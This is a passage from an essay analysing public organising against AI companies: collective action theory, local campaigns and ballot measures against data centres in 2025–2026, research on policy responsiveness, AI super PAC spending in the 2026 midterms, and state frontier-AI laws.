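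In a dictatorship both theories apply, and AI could make organising even harder. In the example of the square, the authorities could prevent the riot by removing the one person with a threshold of 1. Finding that person in a population of millions used to require a large network of informers, but software that reads everyone's messages might do it far more cheaply. Chinese censors already seem to concentrate on preventing people from gathering. In 2013 the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that the censors deleted social media posts that might bring people together in the streets, but left up many that criticised the government.

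### How large groups organise anyway

Real people are less selfish than the ones in Olson's argument. In one type of laboratory game, players can keep their money or put it into a common fund that benefits everyone. A selfish player would contribute nothing, but players typically contribute 40% to 60% of their money in the first round. Contributions then fall in later rounds as generous players see others giving less. Goodwill therefore helps more with starting a campaign than with sustaining it.

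The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how some communities have sustained cooperation for centuries. One case in her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) is Törbel, a Swiss village where farmers share a summer pasture. A rule from 1517 barred farmers from sending more cows there than they could feed through the winter. Neighbours could check this by counting the cows, and the official who fined offenders kept half of each fine, which gave him a selective incentive to do his job. The villagers had made the rules themselves, without a government or a private owner taking over the land.

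Ostrom's cases show that size alone doesn't prevent cooperation. She concentrated on groups of 50 to 15,000 people who depended heavily on a shared resource, a range that includes the invented town of 5,000. But her villagers mainly had to restrain one another, not fight a richer opponent. She also found that such arrangements last longer when outside authorities respect people's right to make their own rules. Her work is therefore more encouraging for a town, a profession or a workplace deciding how to use AI than for a whole nation trying to limit the companies that build it.

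The sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell questioned whether large groups are at a disadvantage. They argued that most people don't need to take part if a small committed core provides the resources to get started. This works best when a public good takes the same resources to provide however many people benefit. A larger group is then more likely to contain a core with enough resources to provide it.

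Suppose one person in 100,000 is willing to give up a job to campaign. A town of 5,000 has only about a 5% chance of containing such a person. A country of ten million has about 100 of them, and they can now find one another online fairly easily. So the diffuse national cause, which looked hopeless in the earlier example, may get full-time campaigners before the town does.

A small group can protect a large public by going to court, as happened with SyRI, the Dutch system for detecting fraud. A few civil society organisations and two well-known writers sued the state, a trade union joined them, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the system violated the right to private life. The ruling protected everyone whose data the system could have searched, and the lawsuit would have cost about the same if the population had been ten times larger.

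The argument is weaker when the opponent can fight back. A company will spend more to defeat a law that would affect a larger market, so the cost of winning does rise with the size of the group. A small core also has to decide what everyone else wants without asking them. If it is wrong, most people can't easily correct it because they are not members. They may end up with a second organised minority that claims to act for them against the first.

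The political scientist James Q. Wilson asked when the public can beat concentrated interests. In work from the 1970s and in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), he sorted policies by whether their benefits and costs fall on a few people or on many. Each of the four combinations produces a different kind of politics, and AI policy has examples of them all.

| Who benefits | Who pays | Wilson's term | An example from AI |
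|---|---|---|---|
| A few | Many | Client politics | A contract that gives one company all of an army's AI work |
| Many | A few | Entrepreneurial politics | A law that limits what the leading AI companies may do |
| A few | Another few | Interest-group politics | A rule that makes AI companies pay authors for using their books |
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | A general tax that pays for income support |

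Client politics is the most dangerous kind for the public, because a company has a strong reason to pursue a government contract and hardly anyone else has a reason to oppose it. A government could therefore come to depend on one supplier without facing organised opposition. Rival suppliers are the most likely to object, but they want the contract for themselves.

By Olson's reasoning, the public should almost never win a law that limits a few powerful companies. Wilson observed that it sometimes does, and credited political entrepreneurs, who turn widespread but passive opinion into pressure by publicising a scandal or using a crisis. A politician may do this to win votes and an activist to build a reputation, which are private rewards that the rest of the public lacks.

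Ralph Nader's campaign for car safety is the standard example of a public benefiting from a change that few of its members worked for. His book *Unsafe at Any Speed* attacked the car industry's safety record in 1965, and General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him. The company's president apologised to a Senate subcommittee in March 1966, and that September Congress passed a law that let the federal government set safety standards for cars, which benefited millions of drivers.

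Public support for outside checks on AI is broad and much of it is passive, so a policy entrepreneur seems to have plenty to work with. Concentration of power is harder to campaign on than car crashes, because there are no victims who can testify to a committee until someone abuses the power. An entrepreneur would probably have to use a scandal about something else, such as a company hiding a dangerous failure, and attach limits on power to the resulting law. Passing the law wouldn't settle the matter. Wilson expected an industry to keep paying close attention to its new regulator after the public had lost interest, so the regulator would hear mostly from the companies it was supposed to control.

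## What have citizens achieved against data centres?

A company that wants to build a data centre needs land, a lot of electricity and, in most places, permission from a local government. This gives people who live nearby a chance to refuse that they don't have when a company trains a model or signs a confidential contract. Since 2025, Americans have refused often enough to provide the best evidence so far on the fourth and fifth steps, organising and winning.

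### How the opposition spread

*$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, by Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local resistance, counted 142 opposition groups in 24 states over roughly the two years to early 2025. *Inside the Box* (Jefferson Public Radio, 2026) reports that the number rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 by March 2026. *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gives 843 for the next quarter, in every state except Hawaii, so by this measure the growth had nearly stopped.

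Some of these groups won quickly. In New Brunswick, New Jersey, a developer wanted to put a small data centre on a site where the city had planned a park. In February 2026, less than two weeks after the plan became public, more than 300 people came to a council meeting in a room built for 80. The council voted unanimously to rule out data centres there and bring back the park.

The people challenging data centres have little else in common. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the movement to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged the pollution from a data centre owned by Elon Musk's xAI. Ohio's campaigners include farmers' advocates, and the best-known campaigner in North Dakota is a software developer. In Congress, a Colorado Republican and a Florida Democrat sponsored a bill to make large data centres pay for their own grid upgrades, which a House committee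 passed 52–0 in July 2026.

Some commentators on the energy industry say that national environmental funders are paying for groups that look spontaneous. Outside money might help explain why the groups multiplied so fast, but it doesn't explain the change in public opinion well. TecnoAndroid's *Data center, il paesino di Harwood vota contro più controlli* (2026) cites polls by Heatmap Pro, the research service of a climate news site, in which support for a data centre near the respondent's home fell from 43% in September 2025 to 21% about a year later. Opposition reached 75% in Heatmap Pro's August poll. Opposition was lower in the Annenberg survey, which allowed a neutral answer.

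### What people object to

Most of the complaints are about living next to a data centre or paying for its electricity. Data Center Watch's first report lists higher utility bills, water use, noise, falling property values and the loss of green space. Isabel Nissley, who covered the Ohio campaigns, said in WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) that the issue had become part of a wider worry about the cost of living. People in several towns were already cutting back and feared rising electricity bills would force them to cut more.

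Tax breaks and secrecy also anger people. In Texas, a sales tax exemption for data centres may soon cost the state a projected $3.3 billion. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quotes an El Paso organiser who said rural voters had noticed that the officials closing their schools for lack of money were giving billions to data centres. Developers often ask officials to sign confidentiality agreements, so residents may learn of a project only weeks before work begins.

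Secrecy is the complaint closest to the concern about concentrated power, because it is about who makes the decisions and whether anyone can check them. But many campaigners do not oppose AI itself. Angela Huffman, president of the campaign group Farm Action, helped defeat a data centre project in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, and says she is not against AI or development in general.

### The tools they used

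The simplest tool is local planning law. By the November election, more than 500 jurisdictions had adopted bans or moratoria (Arria, 2026, *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser*). Many now act before any developer applies, which Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes as a new phase. State governments have moved more slowly. In July 2026, New York paused state permits for the largest data centres for up to a year. By then, lawmakers in 14 other states had considered bills to ban or delay data centres, but six of those bills had failed and a governor had vetoed another (S&P Global, 2026).

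Where officials won't act, residents can sometimes petition to overturn a rezoning decision by referendum, amend the city's charter (its basic law), or recall officials before their terms end. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, 66% of voters backed a rule that the city must ask them before creating large tax subsidy districts. Georgians used elections to their state's five-member utility regulator. Democrats campaigning over electricity bills won two seats in 2025 and a third in November 2026, which gave them control of the regulator for the first time since 1996.

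Petitions often fail before anyone votes. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* (2026) describes several that failed that spring. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the forms lacked legal descriptions of the land. A judge in Independence, Missouri, ruled that residents could not force a vote on a tax incentive. Campaigners in Joplin, Missouri, collected just over half the signatures they needed.

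### How much they have stopped

Three trackers have published totals, and they count different things.

| Tracker | Period | What it counts | Projects | Stated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
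| Heatmap Pro | July–September 2026 | Cancelled after sustained opposition | Not given | $130 billion |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | Stopped after community opposition | 16 | $64 billion |

Data Center Watch's totals include delayed projects, which made up $46 billion of the $64 billion in its first report and may still open. It sells its project-level data, so outsiders can't easily check its totals. Heatmap Pro and Relae both count only projects that were stopped, but for the same three months one total is twice the other. Planned costs are disclosed for only about 60% of projects, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026), so every total in dollars is partly guesswork.

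The number of cancelled projects is a better guide to the trend. Heatmap Pro found two cancellations in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025 (Gizmodo, *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*, 2026). Relae counted 16 in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier (McLaren, *Data center cancellations double*, 2026). Local governments refused seven of those 16 projects and ended four with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. Part of the rise since 2023 comes from the growing number of proposals.

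Most projects meet no organised resistance. As of January 2026, opponents were contesting 99 of 770 planned data centres, according to Bisnow's *'Playing Catch-Up'*. But developers cancelled about 40% of the projects that faced sustained opposition, and Heatmap Pro later put the share for 2026 at about half. Opposition didn't cause all of these cancellations, because developers also drop proposals for lack of power, customers or money. Even so, a group that keeps going for months seems to have a good chance of winning.

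### The votes of 3 November 2026

National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), written once all the results were in, reports 41 local measures in ten states that day, with voters choosing new limits in 40 of them. CNBC also counted 41 in ten states, but other outlets reported 45 or 47. A widely repeated figure of 44 wins out of 47 came from reports published before officials had finished counting.

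The election website Ballotpedia's own total is higher because it covers the whole year. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) reports that Ballotpedia counted at least 50 measures for 2026. Voters had decided 47 of them by 4 November and favoured limits in 46. The other differences between trackers' totals probably come from what each one treats as a single measure. Some articles put the number of states that voted at 13, but The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) names ten.

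Ohio had about half of the measures, 21 in 18 communities, and the side opposed to data centres won all of them. The unofficial results look like this:

| Kind of measure | Number | Vote against data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on all data centres | 3 | 76–82% |
| Ban on data centres above a power limit | 8 | 61–80% |
| Referendum on a rezoning or a developer's agreement | 5 | 79% or more |
| New conditions, such as a planning review or a citywide vote | 4 | 53–87% |
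| Advisory question on allowing data centres | 1 | 87% |

Most of the power limits were 25 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 20,000 American homes. Voters in Piqua and Urbana also recalled officials. Piqua's voters removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, a year after the commissioners approved a data centre for Meta.

Ten of the bans were charter amendments that Conserve Ohio, a volunteer group with members from both parties, had helped residents draft. The group had lawyers and could reuse the same wording in each town. Its campaign for a statewide ban shows how much harder a larger contest is. WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026) reports that volunteers had gathered about 150,000 signatures since April. They needed about 413,000 by July to get on that year's ballot, and did not get enough. High turnout in November has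 raised the requirement to more than 459,000 valid signatures. At the pace so far they would have about 320,000 by July 2027, though the November victories may bring in more volunteers.

### The town that voted the other way

Harwood, a town of about 940 people near Fargo, North Dakota, was the one exception. In August 2025 residents learned that the developer Applied Digital wanted to build a $3 billion data centre there. More than 100 people came to the first public meeting. The council approved the project in early September, and construction began that month.

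Michael Swartz, a software developer who lives in the town, then campaigned for a charter amendment that would require independent reviews and public hearings for large industrial projects. His group needed 40 signatures and collected 91 in three days. Voters rejected the amendment by 325 votes to 105. It would not have stopped the data centre already under construction.

The mayor and the local chamber of commerce had campaigned against the amendment. The site should bring the town about $1.65 million a year in property tax, six times what it collected in 2024, according to Blueconomy's *Harwood, l’unica città americana che ha detto sì ai data center* (2026). That is about $1,750 per resident. A councillor warned that if the amendment passed, the developer might have the site removed from the town's territory, and the town would lose the tax revenue. One resident told reporters that he did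 not like data centres or AI but supported the project because it was good for the town. He said he had been won over after the local power cooperative assured him that bills would not rise.

Harwood's vote was an imperfect test because the town had rewritten the question. Swartz told The Straits Times (*US midterms*, 2026) that with the wording on the ballot "even I would’ve voted no". But the result fits the earlier calculation for the invented town, since Harwood's residents stood to gain money.

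### What the votes say about the public

An optimist can point to how fast people learned. Few Americans had an opinion on data centres in 2023, and three years later citizens had started more than half of the November measures. They won by large margins, in Republican areas as well as Democratic ones. The campaign group Data Center Resistance claims that technology firms and their allies outspent them by about 100 to 1, though it has a reason to exaggerate.

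Cato Institute (2026), which opposes a national ban, correctly objects that the measures ranged from bans to zoning rules and that about half were in one state. But the 11 bans in Ohio passed with an average of about 73% of the vote, while two of the mildest measures, a planning review in Sprigg and a citywide vote in Grove City, got less than 55%. Different towns voted on the bans and the milder measures, so this doesn't show that people prefer bans, but it is hard to argue that voters backed only the cautious proposals.

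A better objection is that few people voted. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, writing for an advocacy outlet, counted 265,967 votes, 77% of them for limits. That is an average of about 6,000 per measure, and the total equals less than 6% of the number of votes cast for governor in Ohio. Most of the places were much smaller than Joliet, Illinois, a city of about 150,000 people where nearly 80% voted for restrictions.

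The places that voted were also not typical, because measures reached the ballot mainly where people were already angry. That may be why Ohio's bans did better than a statewide poll would predict. In that poll, by Ohio Northern University, 55% of adults opposed data centres in their communities, and 57% supported legal restrictions and limits on their power use (Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026)). A statewide ban might still pass, but probably not with 73% of the vote.

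None of this shows that voters were trying to limit the power of AI companies. In polls on motives, respondents mostly cite the environment, bills and quality of life. Harwood suggests that some opponents would change sides if the local deal were better, and the industry has noticed. Two days after the election, OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of the electricity and infrastructure its data centres need. If bills are the main grievance, companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year can afford to resolve it.

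Some measures would outlast such a deal because they change who decides. Grove City's voters must now approve any very large development. A measure in Kansas bans, for ten years, the data centres that use the most water, and only another public vote can lift the ban. These rules give voters a lasting veto over something a powerful company wants, whatever their reasons for adopting them.

### Whether developers gave up or moved

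The published totals don't show what developers did after a defeat. Some abandoned their projects, as QTS did in July 2026 with a 2,100-acre site near a Civil War battlefield in Manassas, Virginia, after protests and legal challenges. Others built anyway. In Saline, Michigan, construction of a $16 billion data centre began a few weeks after residents voted against it, according to Fortune (2026). Developers have also sued local governments over refusals and won some of the cases.

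If one town refuses a data centre, the next town may get it instead. Harwood's mayor said he had signed a confidentiality agreement to stop a project from going to neighbouring Fargo, which later tried to annex the land. Developers often ask for power at several sites when they intend to build at one, so some cancelled projects were probably duplicates.

Developers can also move a project abroad. The Cato Institute cites Google's $15 billion expansion in Malaysia as a sign of this, but Google might have expanded there anyway.

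The industry as a whole was still growing quickly. Data Center Frontier's *CBRE* (2026) reports figures from the property company CBRE showing that construction in the main North American markets reached a record 7,481 megawatts in the first half of 2026, nearly 25% more than a year before. These figures predate the November votes and most of the summer's cancellations. They also reflect decisions companies made a year or two earlier, so the effect of the protests might not appear until 2028.

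Other countries had similar disputes earlier. The council of the Dutch town of Zeewolde approved a very large Meta data centre in December 2021. A local party that opposed it came first in the March 2022 council elections, and Meta suspended the project that month and later dropped it. The Dutch government then restricted new data centres of that size to two areas, where Google and Microsoft already had sites.

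In Chile, residents of Cerrillos campaigned for years against a Google data centre that would have drawn groundwater in a dry region. In 2024 an environmental court partly revoked its permit, and Google said it would start again with an air-cooled design. In Ireland, where data centres use about a fifth of the country's electricity, the grid operator stopped accepting most new ones around Dublin in the early 2020s because it feared shortages. That decision, made by a handful of engineers and regulators, restricted the industry more than most protest movements have.

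### Whether slower construction limits anyone's power

AI companies need computing power to train and run their models, so a shortage of data centres should slow those that want more of it. The delay would help the public with the sixth step, acting in time. Heatmap Pro counted $260 billion in cancelled projects in the first nine months of 2026, about a third of the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expected to spend on data centres and AI that year. This comparison overstates the effect, because the companies spend part of that money abroad and a project's price covers several years.

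The limits also tend to favour companies that already have data centres or approval to build them. Most of the new rules apply only to future projects, and state law often protects those already approved. Nissley expected permitted projects in Ohio to go ahead largely as planned. National Law Review tells investors that existing data centres now face less new competition and may be able to charge higher rents. The Cato Institute worries that small and medium-sized firms will struggle to get the computing power they need. Customers had already leased about 80% of the capacity under construction in CBRE's main markets, so a new company can't easily get space there. The Dutch restriction also favoured established companies, since it confined very large data centres to areas where two of the biggest companies had already built.

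Investors seem to have expected the vote to hurt the large companies too. By midday on the Thursday after the election, the Nasdaq share index was down more than 5%, and shares in the biggest data centre owners had fallen with it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Out Of 45 Data Center Votes Across America* (2026). If the new limits had mainly protected those companies from competition, their shares should have risen. But Democrats had also just won both chambers of Congress, so the fall can't be attributed to the local measures alone. The limits could also have reduced the large companies' value while widening their lead over smaller rivals.

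Slowing construction probably limits how fast the whole industry grows while widening the lead of companies that built early. Campaigners could limit this advantage by asking for rules that also apply to existing data centres, such as charges for electricity and water, or a duty to rent some capacity to competitors. Residents have pressed for the charges because they would lower household bills. Hardly any of the November measures touched on renting capacity to competitors, which would do more to reduce the concentration of power but has no obvious benefit for people living near a data centre.

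## What happens when voters' pressure meets the industry's money?

A town can refuse a data centre, but it can't make an AI company rent computing power to its rivals or let inspectors examine its models. Only a state legislature or Congress can do that, and companies can lobby legislators and fund campaigns against them. Winning, the fifth step, therefore depends partly on how often legislators follow the public when richer people want something else.

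### Whose preferences become law

The best-known study of this question is by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, published in 2014. A LessWrong commenter cited it against the idea that 40% support would be enough. Gilens and Page took 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favoured a particular policy change, and checked whether the change happened within four years. For each question, they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and among people at the 90th percentile, whom they treated as the economic elite. They also recorded which interest groups were for or against the change.

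Gilens and Page found that middle-income support, considered alone, predicted policy fairly well, with a coefficient of 0.64 against 0.81 for elite support. When they put both groups and interest groups into one model, the middle-income coefficient fell to 0.03, while the elite coefficient fell only to 0.76. They concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence, and get what they want mainly when better-off people want it too.

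The middle and the elite want nearly the same things, which makes it hard to estimate their influence separately. Their support for the 1,779 proposals had a correlation of 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error. In *Testing Inferences about American politics*, Bashir (2015) tested the method on artificial data in which he set the middle's true influence. When he set it at about 0.4, more than half the elite's, the estimate was still essentially zero in over 20% of trials. An estimate near zero is therefore weak evidence that the middle is powerless.

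*When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, found that majorities of the rich and the middle class agreed on 89.6% of proposals. On the other 185, the rich got their way 98 times and the middle class 87 times, a gap that could easily be chance. But the rich were better at getting changes made. Changes that most of the rich wanted and most of the middle class did not happened 37% of the time, compared with 26% for changes that only the middle class wanted. People who want new limits on AI companies are asking for a change, so the gap in getting changes made matters more for them.

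Peter Enns, a political scientist at Cornell University who also works for the polling firm Verasight, argued in 2015 that agreement between the middle and the rich protects the middle. His paper *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* showed that policy ends up about where it would if officials followed the middle and ignored the rich. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that getting the policies you want is not the same as having influence over them. This matters especially for AI, because a public that gets its way only because richer people agree has no protection when they disagree. The owners of AI companies have obvious reasons to disagree with the public about limits on those companies.

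Enns returned to the question in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (2026). Gilens had earlier looked only at proposals that one income group supported by at least ten percentage points more than another. Four invented proposals show what can go wrong with this restriction.

| Proposal | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of becoming law |
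|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| B | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| C | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| D | 70% | 50% | 30% |

Enns found Simpson's paradox in Gilens's data, meaning that a trend within each group vanishes when the groups are combined. In a hypothetical case, the affluent might be keener on policies A and B, and the poor on C and D. From A to B, support among the poor rises by 20 points and the chance of adoption rises by 10, and the same happens from C to D. But across all four policies, support among the poor seems not to matter, because the average chance of adoption is 30% whether 30%, 50% or 70% of them are in favour.

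However, the same four proposals also fit a government that responds only to the affluent, since the chance of success rises from 20% to 30% to 40% as affluent people's support rises. Nobody can tell from these numbers whether officials ignore the poor or something else helps the proposals the affluent like more. Enns accepts that Gilens's data can't settle which income group officials respond to, but he finds that policy follows the public as a whole, even after allowing for interest groups.

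The statistician Andrew Gelman wondered whether this changes the political conclusion much. In a blog post, *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated...”* (2026), he pointed out to Enns that proposals still pass more often when the affluent prefer them. Enns answered that the difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to take part in politics, because if officials completely ignored most voters, the public could do nothing.

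None of this research measures the influence of billionaires. A family at the 90th percentile of income earned just over $155,000 in 2022, about what Enns says two public school teachers might earn in Bakersfield, California. The research also leaves out anything that never became a survey question, such as a confidential contract between a government and an AI company.

Bashir found that when at least 80% of middle-income people favoured a change, it happened within four years only 47% of the time. Quinnipiac found 86% support for making AI companies meet independent safety standards. As a rough estimate, if the old rate still applied, such a law would have slightly less than an even chance of passing by 2030, even if nobody spent anything extra to stop it.

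### Two networks with money from the same industry

Two networks of super PACs formed to influence who would write American AI law, and they spent money on the 2026 elections. Super PACs are political committees that may spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. The spending and results below come from a syndicated report that NDTV Profit (2026) carried two days after the vote.

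| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules | Stricter safeguards |
| Prominent donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman | Dario Amodei and other AI safety advocates |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Backed candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Andreessen and Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm, gave $25 million each. Brockman is president of OpenAI. Amodei, the chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, gave Public First $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

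The side asking for regulation also has money from the AI industry. Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that none of it goes to elections. That condition limits how the money can be used, but a group that receives money for policy work can spend more of its other money on campaigns. Anthropic may sincerely want stricter rules, and they may also benefit the company, because it already publishes much of what they would require.

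Lupia's shortcut doesn't work here, because a voter who wanted to oppose the AI companies in 2026 would have found them on both sides. The companies' quarrel may still help the public, much as Russell thought English workers gained when landowners and industrialists fought each other. But it helps only on questions where the companies disagree, and neither network campaigned to make AI companies smaller or less profitable.

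The networks' win rates, 85% and 59%, are a poor measure of their influence. Leading the Future gave widely to candidates in safe seats, who would have won anyway, and two of its races were still uncalled when NDTV Profit published its count. By late October, only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. Donors who support a certain winner usually hope the winner will listen to them after the election.

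Estimates of the total also differ. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker's figure of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, while the two networks' totals add up to about $117 million. State races probably explain some of the gap. Both figures are smaller than the $166 million that the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent, or the more than $445 million that Elon Musk put into the elections.

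Fairshake was the model for the AI networks. In 2024 it spent tens of millions of dollars punishing candidates who wanted tighter rules on cryptocurrency and rewarding likely allies in both parties. Seeing what happened to those candidates can be enough to influence legislators the group never targets.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its example. Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had worked for the software company Palantir, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on advanced AI. In 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for an open congressional seat in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, where the primary winner was almost certain to win the general election.

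The network spent more than $8.1 million against him. Some of its advertisements attacked his time at Palantir, which supplies software to the immigration authorities, rather than his views on AI. That was probably a sensible way to appeal to Manhattan Democrats, and it suggests the network did not expect to win an argument about AI regulation there. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge, using election filings, puts the two networks' combined spending at $21.3 million, out of $50.7 million on all the primaries.

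Bores lost in June, finishing second to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman. The retiring congressman had endorsed Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

Bores lost even though his supporters outspent his opponents by nearly two to one, so money alone does not explain the result. A pessimist could still say that the industry kept out of Congress the person who knew most about regulating it, but Lasher, who won the seat, may vote on AI bills as Bores would have. The endorsement and Lasher's own record may have mattered more than either network, and there is no evidence of how the vote would have gone without the networks.

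The campaign's damage to Leading the Future is easier to see. Brockman had given $25 million and planned to give $25 million more, but backed out after what NDTV Profit calls massive pushback from OpenAI's employees. Ron Conway, an investor and the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October and said he would not give again. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future had announced $140 million in commitments and finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

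The strongest check on the network seems to have come from employees of a donor's company, not directly from voters, and it came after Bores had already lost. Nobody can count how many legislators watched the race and decided not to write a bill like his.

### The November vote

The networks became more cautious after June. Their largest spending on a competitive general election was in South Carolina's Senate race, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham, according to Stan. NDTV Profit puts the total at more than $4.1 million. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won, in one of the year's biggest surprises.

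One poll suggests that the industry's money may now hurt the candidates who receive it. Guardrails Action, which advocates AI regulation, and the polling firm Data for Progress surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About 85% were concerned about AI companies and executives spending money to influence the midterms, while about 72% were concerned about money from the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a lobby group whose spending had become controversial (Common Dreams, 2026). Roughly three-quarters of all respondents and about three in five Republicans said they would be less likely to support a candidate with funding from AI super PACs.

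The sponsor wanted this result, and the poll question identified the source of the money. Voters in an election often don't know the source, because super PACs choose bland names and run advertisements about other subjects. The poll shows that an opponent could use the donations against a candidate, as Andrews tried to do with data centres, but not how many votes that would change.

Candidates backed by industry money don't always do what the donors hope. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was among its biggest beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. On the other side, Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law on advanced AI, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. Two specialists can have a lot of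 influence in a legislature where few members know the subject, even if most voters never notice them.

In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than it would help. The Cato Institute also cites polls from three states that had Senate races. In Ohio, 55% of voters said that "AI and data centers" were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, as did 57% in Texas and 53% in Mississippi. Because the question combined the two, the results don't distinguish voters angry about a nearby data center from voters afraid of losing a job to AI. A separate question asked whether AI would hurt society, and 58% in Ohio, 56% in Texas and 55% in Mississippi agreed, but it did not measure whether that view affected their vote.

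In an October poll by The New York Times and Siena, less than 1% of voters called AI and data centres the most important issue for their vote. That can be consistent with these majorities, because a voter can name several major factors but only one most important issue. The economy still came first for many people, and AI ranked last in several of NBC's exit polls.

### A national swing

The simplest explanation for the results is a general swing against the president's party that had little to do with AI. The president's party has lost House seats at nearly every midterm since the Second World War, and in 2026 voters were also unhappy about prices and the war in Iran. Democrats won both chambers of Congress and the governorships of Georgia, Ohio and Texas. A swing that large would have beaten some Republicans whatever their position on data centres.

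The results for the networks' own candidates support this. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan reports, most Republicans backed by either network lost. If voters had been choosing mainly by AI policy, Republicans backed by Public First should have done noticeably better than those backed by Leading the Future. There were too few of these candidates to draw a firm conclusion, but a swing against the party accounts for both sets of losses.

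A swing to the Democrats doesn't account for everything, since voters in Republican areas also passed limits on data centres on election day. The new governors of Georgia, Ohio and Texas had all promised temporary halts on building data centres, and took tougher positions than their Republican opponents, according to *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026). In the three states' exit polls, voters who called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor leaned Democratic. But Democrats may simply have been more willing to name the issue, and would have voted for their party without it.

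AI probably decided few races but affected what many winners promised. For the public's purposes, the promises may matter more. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden who now works for a progressive advocacy group, expects members of Congress to fear being on the wrong side of voters more than they fear the industry's money. If they believe Graham lost because of data centres, they may act on that belief even if she would have lost anyway.

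### What the states have required

Before November, the main laws on frontier AI, the most capable models of a given time, came from the states. California's history shows how much a bill can shrink before it passes. In 2024 the legislature passed Wiener's Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for severe dangers and be able to shut them down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. After amendments, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

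Wiener's next attempt, Senate Bill 53, became law in September 2025 with Anthropic's endorsement. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, to report serious safety incidents to the state, and to protect employees who raise concerns. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation.

New York's RAISE Act was also weakened. The version that passed the legislature in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after securing changes that removed the prohibition, cut the fines and brought it close to California's law. It still requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and it takes effect in January 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the amended version. Illinois has also legislated on frontier AI.

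The California and New York laws mostly require safety paperwork. A company can comply with both and still buy its competitors, keep its best model for itself or sell a head of state an AI system that obeys only him. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes help with biological weapons, but not a few people gaining unchecked power.

Some of the paperwork could help with the first step, which is noticing. California's largest developers must send the state summaries of the risks they find from using their own models internally, and Hadshar worries that outsiders won't know what companies keep to themselves. But these summaries go to an emergency agency, not to the public. Protecting employees may be more useful, because they could be the first to see an attempt to build a hidden loyalty into a model. The protection covers warnings about catastrophic danger, so an employee worried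 only about who controls the model would be less clearly protected.

Polls have generally shown broad support for regulating AI, but Newsom vetoed the stronger of California's two bills, and Hochul weakened New York's before signing it. That fits Wilson's view that companies keep paying attention after the public has lost interest.

### The attempt to override the states

The industry has mainly asked for pre-emption, a national law that overrides state laws on the same subject. It argues that 50 different sets of rules would slow development and give China an advantage (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*).

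In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. State attorneys general from both parties, child-safety campaigners and Republican governors objected. On 1 July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. The margin overstates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the provision's leading supporter, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail.

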